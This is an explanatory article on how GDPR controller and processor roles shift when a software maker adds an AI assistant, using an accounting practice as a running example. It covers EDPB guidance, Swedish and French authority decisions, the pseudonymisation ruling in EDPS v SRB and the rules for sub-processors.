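# When an AI feature turns a software tool into a data processor under privacy law

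## How privacy law assigns roles, and what an AI feature does with data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the European Union's main privacy law. It governs the processing of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with such data, including collecting, storing, consulting, passing on and erasing it. An organisation's duties depend on its role. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller and has most of the duties. An organisation that handles the data for a controller is a processor and has fewer. A company that only sells a program, and never handles the data its buyers put into it, normally has neither role.

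Many AI features send the user's text to a server. A company that used to sell a tool may then be handling its customers' data and have new duties under privacy law.

An accounting practice of twelve people, for example, keeps the books of 200 clients, most of them small businesses, in a program installed on its own computers. The files hold names, bank details, invoices and, where a client has staff, wages. The software maker sells licences and sends out updates, and the client files stay on the practice's machines. Then an update adds an AI assistant that nobody at the practice ordered. Employees can now type a question about a client's accounts, or ask for a draft letter, in a box at the side of the screen and get a reply in ordinary sentences.

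### Controller, processor, joint controllers, or none of these

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines the controller as the person or body that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, meaning why and how the data is processed. Article 4(8) defines a processor as a person or body that processes personal data on a controller's behalf. Under Article 26, controllers that together determine the purposes and means of the same processing are joint controllers.

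The standard reading of these articles comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) do not bind the courts, but the same authorities enforce the law, so companies take the guidelines seriously. The EDPB notes that the concepts of controller and processor have not changed since the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which long predates AI assistants.

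A processor must be a separate entity from the controller and must process personal data on the controller's behalf. One department of a firm therefore cannot be a processor for another, and employees who work under the firm's direct authority count as part of the firm. When the bookkeeper types a question into the new assistant, she acts as part of the practice and has no separate role under privacy law.

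The EDPB illustrates joint control with a travel agency, an airline and a hotel chain. If the agency only sends customers' details to the airline and the hotel chain to book seats and rooms, each company is a separate controller for its own processing. If the three then build a common booking platform and agree which data it will store and who may see them, they become joint controllers for the platform. Each remains the sole controller for any processing it does outside the platform.

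A supplier that neither makes decisions about personal data nor handles them for anyone falls outside the GDPR's definitions, and the law has no name for it. The GDPR does little more than encourage product makers, in Recital 78, to consider data protection when they design their products. The line between such a supplier and a processor can be fine. In the EDPB's examples, an outside technician who comes in to fix a bug and might see some personal data by accident is not a processor. A company that provides general IT support is a processor, even though nobody hired it to handle personal data, because its technician inevitably has systematic access to them. Before the update, the maker of the bookkeeping program was further from the data than either technician.

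In all these definitions the role falls on a company or other body, or on a person trading alone, and never on the program. An assistant therefore cannot be a processor, however independently it seems to work. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) takes the same approach to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out with tools such as email. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats agents as something that controllers and processors use to carry out their processing. The useful question is therefore which company, if any, handles personal data when somebody uses the assistant.

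Although clients hire the practice, it is a controller for its bookkeeping and tax work because it decides for itself what data it needs from each client and when to delete them. The EDPB gives the example of an accounting firm, which is a controller when it audits a company's books and decides for itself, under the law on auditing, which data it needs and how long to keep them, but a processor when it follows a client's very detailed instructions and has no specific legal obligations of its own. If the practice also ran one client's payroll strictly on that client's instructions, it would be a processor for that job. Any company that handled the payroll data for the practice through the assistant would then be a sub-processor, meaning a processor engaged by another processor.

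### The tests

The EDPB insists that the parties' roles depend on what they actually do and that they cannot negotiate those roles away. A contract stating whether the software maker is a processor is evidence of its role, and the wording is a fair guide when nothing casts doubt on it. If the parties' conduct differs from the contract, their conduct determines their roles. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company hires a marketing firm to advertise to the company's customers, under a contract that names the firm as a processor. The firm then also uses the customer database to develop its own business. It is a controller for that extra use, and it has broken the law by becoming one.

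A supplier can dictate the terms of its service and still be a processor. Large online storage providers, for example, offer every customer the same service, with little or nothing the customer can adjust. The EDPB still treats the customer as the controller, because the customer chose the service for its own purposes. It treats the provider as a processor, as long as the provider only stores the data for its customers and on their instructions. The customer must, however, get a detailed description of the service and actively approve how the provider will process the data.

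When a company runs a language model as an online service, its role depends far more on what it does with its customers' text than on who owns the model. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) suggests that such a company may find it difficult to be a mere processor because it owns the model. Outside contractors wrote the report for the EDPB's Support Pool of Experts, and it does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's own position. The inference is weak, because a storage provider owns its servers and software and writes the terms, and it can still be a processor. The EDPB also warns against using concepts from intellectual property law, such as who created or owns something, to decide who is the controller.

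One company can also hold several roles at once, because the law attaches a role to each processing operation, or set of operations, and not to the company as a whole. For example, an email provider is normally the controller of the traffic and billing data it needs to run the service, while whoever wrote a message is normally the controller of the personal data inside it. The EDPB warns that seemingly unconnected operations may, taken together, serve a joint purpose by jointly chosen means. The companies involved may then be joint controllers of the whole set.

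A processor can make some decisions about how data is processed and remain a processor. The EDPB distinguishes essential means, which only the controller may decide, from non-essential means, which a processor may decide. The essential means are which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who gets access. Non-essential means are practical matters such as the choice of hardware or software and the details of security. For example, an employer that hires a payroll company tells it whom to pay, how much, by what date, how long to keep the records and what to disclose to the tax office. The payroll company remains a processor even though it picks its own software and decides which of its staff get access. If it began to keep the records for ten years in case they proved useful, it would be making a decision that belongs to the employer.

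With AI features, a choice that looks technical can still be essential. Swapping one AI model for another sends the text to a new recipient if the new model runs on another company's servers, and a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor. Changing a setting can also be an essential choice. The EDPB counts adjusting a service's parameters as a decisive influence on the means if it influences whose data the service will process, even when the person adjusting them never sees the data. An example is an option that lets the assistant search the files of all 200 clients instead of just the one on the screen.

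The EDPB has not written a separate test for AI. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026, version for public consultation) deal with companies that gather training data from the internet. They call for the same case-by-case analysis of who is a controller, joint controller or processor.

### What follows from each role

A controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person concerned, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests is the most flexible. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finished in November 2026, set out three conditions for relying on it, all of which must hold. The interest must be legitimate, which means lawful, clearly articulated and present at the time. The processing must be necessary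 for that interest, which means no less intrusive method would work just as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The controller must assess these conditions and document the result before processing starts. A processor relies on its controller's legal basis and does not make this assessment itself.

Under Article 28, a controller that uses a processor must also have a written contract with it, called a data processing agreement. Among other things, the agreement must bind the processor to the controller's documented instructions, which are recorded directions that limit what the processor may do with the data.

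| | Controller | Joint controllers | Processor | Supplier without a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Needs one of the six in Article 6 | Each needs one | Relies on the controller's | Needs none |
| Notices | Must tell people what it does with their data (Articles 13 and 14) | Agree who tells them, and make the essence of their arrangement available | Owes none, but helps the controller answer people's requests | Owes none |
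| Security | Must protect the data (Article 32) | Each must; they may divide the tasks | Must protect the data, and tell the controller of a breach without undue delay | No duty under the GDPR |
| Contracts | Data processing agreement with each processor (Article 28) | Arrangement on who does what (Article 26) | The same agreement; must pass its duties on to any sub-processor | Ordinary licence |
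| Liability | Fines and damages for unlawful processing | Fines and damages; people may exercise their rights against any of them | Fines and damages if it breaches its own duties or departs from lawful instructions | None under the GDPR |

Liability can extend further than the table shows. A processor is fully liable to the controller for its sub-processors' failures. When several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage, Article 82 lets the injured person claim full compensation from any one of them, and they then divide the cost among themselves.

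Because roles depend on facts, a company can take one on without noticing. The EDPB treats an organisation as a controller even if it wrongly believed that it was not processing personal data. A company can also be a processor without an agreement, but the missing agreement is itself an infringement, and an authority can fine both the controller and the processor for it. If the update made the software maker a processor and nobody signed an agreement, the practice and the software maker were both in breach from the first request that contained a client's name.

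The EU AI Act, which Fazlioglu (2026) describes in *EU AI Act* as a product safety regulation, defines its own roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. These roles do not settle the GDPR roles, because they depend on who supplies or uses a system, not on who decides about personal data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the company that supplies the model may not be the one that supplies the system built on it.

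### The path of one request

To apply the tests to the assistant, one has to know what operations there are. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to know why a bakery's wage bill rose in March, and types that question into the box. What happens next varies from product to product, but the steps are broadly these:

1. The program builds a prompt, the full text that the AI model will read. It takes the bookkeeper's question and adds material that it retrieves from the files, such as the bakery's payroll for February and March. It may also add her earlier questions and some standing instructions that the software maker wrote.
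2. The program passes the prompt to the model. The model may run on the practice's own computer, or on a server that belongs to the software maker or to another company.
3. The model generates an answer, and the program displays it: two bakers got a raise, and a third started on 10 March.
4. Whoever runs the model or the software around it may keep logs, which are records of the request and often include the whole prompt and answer.
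5. The feature may store some of the exchange as memory, so that it can add it to later prompts.
6. Somebody may use the stored prompts and answers for training, either to build a new model or to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on narrower data.

Steps 1 to 3 happen every time. Steps 4 to 6 are optional, and a product may include any of them or none.

The bookkeeper typed a dozen words and named nobody, but the prompt contained the names and wages of everyone on the bakery's payroll. Most of the personal data come in at step 1, and someone who looks only at what staff type will miss them. The bakery's employees are not the practice's clients, and they have probably never heard of the practice or its software maker. Nannini and colleagues list what AI agents do in finance departments (read invoices, check them against purchase orders, trigger payments, reconcile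 accounts) and say the GDPR applies because these tasks involve the data of employees and vendors.

At step 2, the data may pass through other systems besides the model. The EDPB Support Pool of Experts describes filters that screen the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer on its way back, and some of these filters are themselves language models. If another company runs the filter, it receives the data too. The answer at step 3 needs the same care as the files it came from because it contains information about three identifiable people, and that information may be wrong.

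A company may keep logs to trace faults or to see where answers fall short. Their legal significance depends on how long the company keeps them and why. How long to keep data is one of the essential means, so a processor that holds logs for its customer must keep them for the period the customer approved. If it keeps them to improve its own product, it is pursuing its own purpose. Memory raises a related difficulty. The EDPB Support Pool of Experts warn that systems that carry context from one exchange to the next can build up sensitive data over long sessions, and recommend letting users edit and delete what the system has stored. At the practice, a remark made in March about one baker's sick leave could reappear in an answer in October.

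Training is the step furthest removed from the bookkeeper's question, because she already has her answer and the bakery gains nothing from it. According to the EDPB Support Pool of Experts, companies often anonymise and filter the text before training on it. In their overview of roles, a model provider is a processor when it handles prompts and answers on its customer's instructions, and a controller for any retraining of its model that goes beyond those instructions. The same company can therefore be a processor at step 2 and a controller at step 6 for the same sentence about the baker.

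The bookkeeper can see the question she typed and the answer that came back, but not where the model runs or whether anyone kept a copy. The EDPB expects a controller to be fully informed about the means of processing, and expects a processor to explain how its systems work, where the data are, who has access to them, how long it keeps them and which sub-processors it uses. The practice will have to get this information from the software maker.

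## When a software maker starts processing data for its customers

Before the update, the maker of the bookkeeping program had no role under the GDPR. It becomes a processor if it itself processes personal data on behalf of the practice. If the data never reach the maker, it has no role, no matter how much its program does with them on the practice's computers. If the maker receives the data and uses them for its own purposes, it is a controller for that use.

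The first part of the definition, processing personal data, is easy to meet because almost any handling of data counts and the GDPR sets no minimum quantity or duration. The second part, acting on the customer's behalf, depends on whose interest the company serves. The EDPB compares it to delegation. A company can receive personal data while doing a job for a customer without acting on the customer's behalf. In one EDPB example, a company books airport taxis for its staff on a taxi firm's website and gives the passengers' names. The taxi firm is a controller because it sells transport and decides which details to collect and how long to keep them. An AI assistant differs from the taxi firm's service because handling the customer's text is the service itself.

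The French data protection authority (CNIL) published its *Guide du sous-traitant*, a handbook for processors, in 2017, before the GDPR took effect. Under the guide, software publishers and hardware makers fall outside the rules to the extent that they neither have access to personal data nor process them. Hosting companies, maintenance firms and software integrators that do have access are processors. The exemption depends on what a publisher does, so a publisher loses it when its new assistant sends customers' prompts to the publisher's servers.

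### What the Swedish authority told an AI supplier

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, examined the same condition in *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer*, published in June 2026 after it had advised Eggsplain for three months. Eggsplain supplies servers, space in selected data centres and an app store with AI applications, which run on other companies' models. The report is guidance and does not settle a dispute, and IMY notes that new laws or court rulings could change its assessments. IMY assesses each of the supplier's activities separately. Neither the type of service nor access to data determines the supplier's role on its own.

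A supplier that sells, leases, delivers or installs a server normally has no role under privacy law, because none of this involves processing personal data. If the supplier also moves the customer's existing databases, user accounts or logs to the new server, it processes personal data for the customer and can be a processor, even if it does nothing more once the server is running.

A supplier can get into serious trouble if it treats a data migration as a purely technical job. Two medical laboratories asked Dedalus Biologie, a French software company, to move their data from one of its programs to another, and it extracted more data than the job required. According to the law firm Goodwin's *French Data Protection Authority Fined Medical Software Provider for GDPR Violations* (2022), Dedalus argued that the customers had approved the migration through after-sales support tickets. CNIL, the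 French data protection authority, replied that the tickets only described what the support team had done and did not prove that the customers had given instructions or approval. The investigation had begun with a leak of health data about some 500,000 patients. CNIL fined the company 1.5 million euros, in part for lacking a proper data processing agreement, according to the law firm Cooley's *Breach of Patients' Data Leads to Heavy Sanctions in France*.

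Distributing an AI application is closer to selling a server. In IMY's first scenario, a supplier offers another company's application through an app store without altering the model. The supplier normally has no role in the customer's use of the application, provided that it does not process personal data during that use or decide the purposes or essential means of processing. It may still be the controller of the contact details it needs for accounts, licences and invoices. Almost every software maker is a controller in this narrow sense, but this does not affect its role with respect to the client files.

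IMY's other three scenarios concern fine-tuning, which can make the supplier a processor, a controller or a joint controller. The Swiss data law website datenrecht.ch found no surprises in the report but doubted that anyone could separate the four scenarios so precisely in practice. That doubt is reasonable even for plain distribution, because a supplier that believes it never handles customer data may later release an update that sends some of that data back to it.

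Once the application is in use, the customer is normally the controller, because it decides what to use the application for and which data to put in. A supplier that operates, maintains or provides the technical environment can be a processor. This seems to conflict with IMY's statement that leasing out a server gives no role, since a leased server is also a technical environment. The difference probably depends on who runs the server once it holds data. If the customer keeps the leased server in a back room and is the only one to log in, the supplier is only leasing out equipment and is not a processor. A supplier that keeps the same server in its own data centre and looks after the backups is a processor, because it stores the customer's data.

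Similar distinctions apply to support work. A supplier that uses its customer's database to answer support requests from the customer's own customers is normally a processor. A supplier that the customer calls in to fix a software fault need not be a processor, as long as any access to personal data is temporary and secondary to finding the fault. A supplier that reviews old support tickets to improve its own helpdesk is normally a controller, because it decided to use the data that way. IMY also describes an IT company that lends a consultant to a public authority. The company may have neither role if the consultant works under the authority's direction and in systems that the authority controls, because the consultant is then in effect part of the authority's staff.

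If a technician from the software maker looks at a bookkeeper's screen for ten minutes to find out why the AI assistant will not start, the maker is probably neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR. But if its helpdesk routinely copies client files to its own computers to reproduce faults, the maker is a processor.

### Four designs of the same assistant

The box at the side of the bookkeeper's screen could look the same in all four of the following designs, but they send the prompt to different places, and this changes the maker's role.

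In the simplest design, the model runs on the practice's own computer. The maker supplies the model with the program and updates both. When the bookkeeper asks about the bakery's wage bill, the program reads the payroll and the model writes an answer, and no data leaves the office. Like IMY's distributor, the maker is neither a controller nor a processor, and the same is true of the company that trained the model. The practice is still a controller and still needs a legal basis for what it does with the payroll, but it has not involved anyone else in the processing.

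In another design, the practice opens its own account with a model provider. The provider issues an account key, a code that identifies the account with each request, and the practice pastes it into the program's settings. The program builds the prompt on the practice's computer and sends it straight to the provider, which bills the practice. The maker receives none of the data and has no role in processing it. The provider is the practice's processor, so the practice needs a data processing agreement with it. The practice also has to choose the provider and check its terms, which many small firms would rather leave to the maker.

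The maker can still be a processor even if it decides what goes into the prompt. If its program attaches two months of payroll to every question about wages, the maker seems to have chosen which data to process, which is one of the essential means. A company can also be a controller without ever seeing the data, as in the EDPB's example of a company that commissions market research, writes the questions and receives only statistics. But that company ordered the research for its own purposes, and the maker has no purpose of its own in the bakery's wage bill. It offers a feature that works in a certain way, and the practice chooses to use it, much as the customer of a standard storage service accepts how that service works. This reasoning is convincing only if the practice knows what the program attaches, because it cannot approve something it has not heard of.

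An account key in the settings also does not prove that the prompt travels directly. The program might send both the key and the prompt to the maker's server, perhaps so that the server can add the maker's standing instructions. In that case the maker receives the text, and the assistant uses the relay design.

In a relay, the maker holds the account with the model provider and includes the cost in its subscription. Each prompt goes to the maker's server, which checks the licence and forwards the text, and the answer comes back the same way. The maker is a processor because it receives the bakers' names and wages and passes them on for the practice's purposes. Personal data are incidental to its business of selling bookkeeping software, but they are also incidental to the work of the IT support company in the EDPB's example, which is still a processor. The model provider becomes a sub-processor.

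Finally, the maker can run both the model and the software around it on its own servers. It is still a processor, but the chain is shorter because there is no outside model provider. If the maker downloaded a model that another company trained, that company never receives a prompt and has no role in the processing. If the maker rents its servers, the hosting company is a sub-processor because it stores or handles the data for the maker.

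| Design | Who outside the practice receives the prompt | Role of the software maker | Role of the model provider | Data processing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the practice's computer | Nobody | None | None | Not needed for the assistant |
| Practice's own account key | The model provider | None | Processor | Practice with model provider |
| Relay through the maker's servers | The maker, then the model provider | Processor | Sub-processor | Practice with maker, and maker with model provider |
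| Maker hosts everything | The maker, and any hosting company it uses | Processor | The maker is the model provider | Practice with maker, and maker with any hosting company |

The roles in the table apply when the practice is the controller and nobody uses the text for other purposes. If the practice is itself a processor for a job, the processors in the table become sub-processors for that job.

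A maker that moves from account keys to a relay takes on new duties under the GDPR, though it may see the move as a billing change that spares customers some trouble. According to CNIL, the maker must keep a written register of the customers it processes data for and what it does for them. It must warn a customer whose instruction seems to break data protection law, and must delete or return the data when the service ends. It may also need a data protection officer, a person who oversees its compliance. CNIL gives the example of a family shop in a single town that hires a firm for web analytics and targeted advertising. The firm must appoint an officer because it has many such customers and so processes data on a large scale, but the shop need not because its own processing is small. A maker that relays prompts for thousands of small practices should likewise assess the scale of its processing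 across all its customers, particularly if the payroll files contain health data such as sick leave.

### Prompts in memory, encrypted relays and crash reports

A maker is a processor even if its relay holds the prompt in working memory only for the few seconds the model needs, then discards it without any employee reading it. The maker has still received personal data and passed them on, and processing includes automated operations. IMY's migration example supports this, since a short job with a definite end was enough there.

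The exception for incidental access does not cover a relay either. It covers cases such as a technician glimpsing a wage slip while repairing a program, but a relay exists to carry prompts, and personal data pass through it every working day. A processor that keeps no data does have lighter duties, because it has less to leak and nothing to return or delete when the contract ends.

It is harder to decide whether the maker is a processor if the program encrypts the prompt so that only the model provider can decrypt it, and the maker forwards text it cannot read. Ordinary internet encryption does not raise this question, because the maker's relay decrypts the prompt on arrival and can read it. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which an employer hires a hosting company to store encrypted data. The hosting company only stores the data and does not determine whether they are personal, but it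 is still a processor because storage is processing. Forwarding is processing too, so it is hard to see why the maker would not also be a processor. A processor's duties also make sense for a company that cannot read the data, because it can still lose them or let an intruder copy them, and the practice would want to know.

A maker with no role under privacy law can easily acquire one through crash reports. Suppose the model runs on the practice's computer, but when the program crashes, it automatically sends the maker a report containing the bookkeeper's last prompt. The bakery's payroll is now on the maker's server. The maker might call this incidental access, and it may be right about a single report that a technician opens, uses and deletes. The argument is much weaker for a database that collects reports from every customer and keeps them for months, because that access is neither rare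 nor temporary.

If the maker holds the reports to repair faults for the customers who sent them, it is probably their processor. If it analyses the reports to improve its product, it is probably a controller, like IMY's supplier with the old support tickets. The maker can avoid both roles by having the program remove the text of prompts and answers from each report before it leaves the customer's computer.

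### Names replaced by codes

A more ambitious maker could have the program replace the names in each prompt with codes, so that the relay receives a question about Employee A and Employee B. The list that connects codes with names would stay on the practice's computer, where the program would put the names back into the answer. Under privacy law, this is pseudonymisation, which means changing data so that nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information that is kept separately and protected. The data are still personal for the practice because it has the list, but it is less obvious that they are personal for the maker.

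The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) (EDPS v SRB, C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it took charge of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, and wrote down or converted its investors' holdings. It asked Deloitte, an auditing and advisory company, to assess whether the bank's shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings, and later invited them to comment. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants and sent Deloitte the 1,104 that concerned Deloitte's assessment. Each comment had a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could connect with a name.

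Some participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court of Justice interprets its definitions the same way as the GDPR's.

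Under the Court of Justice's ruling, the same comment can be personal data for the SRB, which has the list of names, but not for Deloitte, which does not. The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are personal data for everyone as long as the list exists somewhere. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. A means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money or work that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. This part of the test would be pointless if the existence of a list were enough to make the data personal for everyone.

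That result holds only if Deloitte cannot undo the coding while it works on the comments and cannot identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by cross-checking with other information. The Court of Justice did not find that Deloitte met these conditions. It decided the point about the privacy statement on a different ground and sent the rest of the case back to the General Court.

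The maker of the bookkeeping program would often fail these conditions. Removing three names from the payroll of a named bakery does little to hide who the bakers are, especially if the records show that one of them started on 10 March. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board adopted in July, give the example of a street with many people in black suits and many people with dogs, where the only person with both is identifiable. The maker could look up the bakery's website or pay someone to investigate. The EDPB gives little weight to the maker's lack of desire to do so, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. A contractual promise not to identify anyone can support technical safeguards, but it is not the same as a legal prohibition.

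The maker also wrote the program that replaces names with codes and can change it with the next update, so it may struggle to show that it could never undo the coding. The program will also sometimes miss a name, such as a nickname the bookkeeper typed into her question. The EDPB treats a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data as entirely personal, unless someone handles the two parts separately. The maker only has to reduce the likelihood of identification to an insignificant level. It may manage that for a question about totals in a large payroll, but is unlikely to for one about three people in a shop.

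CNIL rejected a similar argument in September 2024, when it fined Cegedim Santé, a French maker of medical software, 800,000 euros. Doctors use the company's program to manage appointments, patient files and prescriptions. *CNIL fines health data management software*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the company invited some of these doctors to join an "observatory" and then extracted data from their patient records for studies. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *CEGEDIM SANTÉ*, CNIL found that the data were only pseudonymised, not anonymous, and that patients could still be re-identified. The decision came a year before EDPS v SRB, but a finding that re-identification is possible would also count against a maker under the newer test.

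If the coding is good and the maker really cannot identify anyone, its best argument is the judgment itself. The Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient, in that case Deloitte, which was working for the SRB under a contract. It also reasoned that the law cannot impose duties that require identifying people, such as the duty to inform them, on a company that is in no way able to identify them. A maker that sees only "Employee B" cannot help when one of the bakers asks for a copy of her data. If the data are not personal for the maker, it does not meet the GDPR's definition of a processor, and guidelines cannot override that definition.

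The best argument against the maker is that a processor acts for someone who can identify the people concerned. The EDPB holds that a company processing information on behalf of a controller must judge from the controller's position whether the information is personal. In its example, an online shop sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The shop can identify the customers, so the data are personal for the agency too, and the agency is a processor. Otherwise a controller could escape the GDPR's protections by outsourcing the work. For example, if the practice coded the names and used a relay, the maker would have no legal duty to keep the wage data secure or to report a breach. Most of a processor's duties, including security and deletion, do not require it to identify anybody, which weakens the maker's argument that it would have duties it could not perform.

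Using a company's role to decide whether data are personal is somewhat circular, because the role itself depends on personal data. The EDPB avoids this by asking first for whom the company handles the information, and only then whether it is personal. The judgment in EDPS v SRB does not rule out that approach. The Court of Justice saw no need to examine the EDPS's argument that Deloitte's contract with the SRB made a difference, and it held that the right perspective depends on the circumstances of each case. Covington's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (Inside Privacy, 2026) calls the board's position striking because the case concerned precisely the sharing of data with a processor, although the court could not take this into account. Describing Deloitte as a processor is itself questionable, since the judgment refers to it as an independent valuer.

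The EDPB reaches a different result for a recipient that uses the data for its own purposes. In its example, a hospital gives an independent institute extracts from patient records that do not by themselves identify anyone. The institute decides what to study and how, and never returns the data, so whether the data is personal in its hands depends only on whether it can identify the patients. As the law firm E+H points out, whether a recipient is a processor or independent may therefore decide whether it has personal data at all. This means a company that follows a customer's instructions can have more duties than one that acts for itself. The bookkeeping assistant is like the agency, because the maker handles the prompt to answer the practice's question and sends the result back.

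The Court of Justice held that coded data are personal for a transfer if it cannot be ruled out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people in them. The EDPB concludes that the data are then indirectly personal for the company transferring them too. A software maker that relays prompts to a model provider would therefore have to consider whether the provider could identify people from them, as well as whether it could do so itself.

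The EDPB's draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026 and does not bind the courts. The EU legislature may also change the law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed reforms, would write parts of the judgment into the definition of personal data. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, the EDPB opposed that change. For now, a maker has more to lose by relying on the codes than by signing a data processing agreement. An unnecessary agreement wastes some time on paperwork, but a maker that wrongly refuses to sign one risks a fine from the authorities that wrote the draft.

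Using codes instead of names would not remove the practice's own duties. The Court of Justice held that the SRB had to name Deloitte as a possible recipient whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte, because the duty to inform is part of the relationship between the controller and the people concerned. That reasoning probably applies here too, although those people had given their comments to the SRB directly. The practice gets the bakers' data through the bakery, and Article 14 of the GDPR sets its own timetable and exceptions for data collected indirectly. Where the practice must give the bakers a notice, it should list the maker as a recipient, or at least the maker's category of company, even if the maker sees only Employee A, Employee B and Employee C.

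## AI features added to services that already hold customer data

Much business software now runs online, and the company behind it stores its customers' files from the first day. Suppose the accounting practice had moved its 200 clients' books to such a service years ago. The software maker is already a processor and has a data processing agreement with the practice. When an update adds the AI assistant, the maker remains a processor, but it now does something new with the files and may send them to a company that has never had them before. The practice must have instructed the maker to do the new work and authorised any new company that receives the data. Both sides may overlook these requirements because the maker was already a processor before the update.

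### Whether the customer's instructions cover a new feature

Under Article 28(3)(a) of the GDPR, a processor may process personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires the processing. The rule extends to sending data outside the EU. The EDPB accepts instructions in any written form that the parties can keep on record, including email. A processor may also suggest instructions, which take effect once the controller accepts them. Customers of an online service rarely write their own instructions. In practice, their instructions consist of the contract the maker drafted, the accompanying product description, and the settings the customer chooses.

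If an administrator at the practice turns the assistant on, the practice has given an instruction, and the maker can record who gave it and when. If the maker turns it on and nobody at the practice changes the setting, the maker needs another instruction to rely on, usually in the contract.

An employee's question can supply part of the missing instruction. When the bookkeeper asks why the bakery's wage bill rose, she acts for the practice, and the maker does what she asked. But she may not know that another company runs the model or that the maker keeps a copy of the exchange, so her question can hardly count as approval of either. A feature that works in the background involves no question at all. For example, the maker's program might read all 200 clients' files overnight to build an index, so that the assistant can search them quickly. Only the contract or a separate instruction could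 justify that.

The maker will argue that the practice bought a service that develops over time rather than a fixed list of functions. Nobody expects to sign a new agreement for a faster search or another kind of chart. An older version of Microsoft's data protection agreement let the company introduce new terms along with new features. The new terms bound only customers who used those features. If the terms were materially worse, Microsoft promised to give the customer a choice without removing existing functions.

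The maker can add that it uses the same data for the same purpose, because the practice stores the wage records to do the bakery's books and the assistant helps with that work. *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI* (2025), guidance for public bodies from Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, seems to support this point. It treats AI as a means and not a purpose in itself, and a processor has some freedom to choose the means.

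The main reply is that an instruction to do whatever the maker adds later would set no limits, and the maker would in effect be instructing itself. Even the customer of a standard storage service has to approve a description of the service, and the practice cannot have approved a description that did not exist when it signed. The EDPB expects a processor to notify customers directly of changes to its standard data processing agreement and get their approval, rather than only publish the changes on a website. A processor's freedom to choose the means of processing also does not extend to essential means, such as who receives the data and how long anyone keeps them.

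Which side is right depends mostly on whether the feature changes any of those essential means. An assistant that runs on the maker's existing servers, reads only the file on the screen and discards the prompt after answering changes none of them. The existing instructions probably cover it, particularly if the maker described it to the practice beforehand and it does nothing until somebody asks a question. An assistant that keeps every conversation for a year or sends prompts to a new company does change one. The overnight index is a harder case because the maker already stores all the files, but the index could let a bookkeeper who works for 20 clients get answers drawn from the other 180 clients' files. IMY stresses that an organisation needs good access control when it uses AI built into a service that can reach its data.

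Whether an AI feature is on by default matters less than what it does. A harmless feature does not become unlawful just because it is on by default. But if the maker needs a new instruction from the customer, a default set by the maker does not count as one. If the maker processes the data without that instruction, it breaks the GDPR and may become a controller for the new processing.

### How a maker adds a model provider

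Before the maker sends prompts to a model provider as its sub-processor, it needs the practice's written authorisation under Article 28(2), which may be specific or general. A specific authorisation covers a named company, and if the customer does not answer a request for one, the EDPB treats the request as refused. A general authorisation lets the maker choose its sub-processors, but the maker must tell the practice about each intended addition or replacement so that the practice can object. If the practice does not object in time, the maker may treat its silence as consent.

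A customer that does not object to a new provider authorises the use of that company, but not a new use of the data. Suppose the maker announces that it has added a model provider to its list, and the practice does not reply. The maker may now use that provider for work within the practice's instructions. If those instructions did not cover an assistant that reads the payroll, the maker still may not use the provider for one.

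The GDPR sets no notice period and leaves the parties to agree on one. The EDPB expects the maker to tell customers about each new sub-processor, not just list it on a web page for them to check. To decide whether to object, the practice would need to know which data the new company will receive, for what task, in which country and from what date.

The GDPR also does not specify what happens after an objection. Some contracts let the customer switch off the feature and keep the rest of the service, while others only let it cancel the whole service. This matters to the practice, which is unlikely to move 200 clients' books to another service just because it dislikes one model provider.

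Article 28(4) then requires the maker to impose the same data protection obligations on the model provider as the practice imposed on the maker. The EDPB accepts different wording if the obligations are the same in substance. Suppose the practice's agreement requires the maker to delete each prompt once the assistant has answered, but the model provider keeps all prompts for 30 days to look for misuse. Before sending the provider any prompts, the maker has to negotiate an exception, find another provider or get the practice to agree to the 30 days.

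If the model provider then leaks the bakery's payroll through poor security, the practice can hold the maker fully liable, even if the maker's security was good. The maker can try to recover what it pays from the provider. A small software maker may therefore be liable for the security failures of a much larger company whose servers it has never inspected.

### What a controller has to know about the chain

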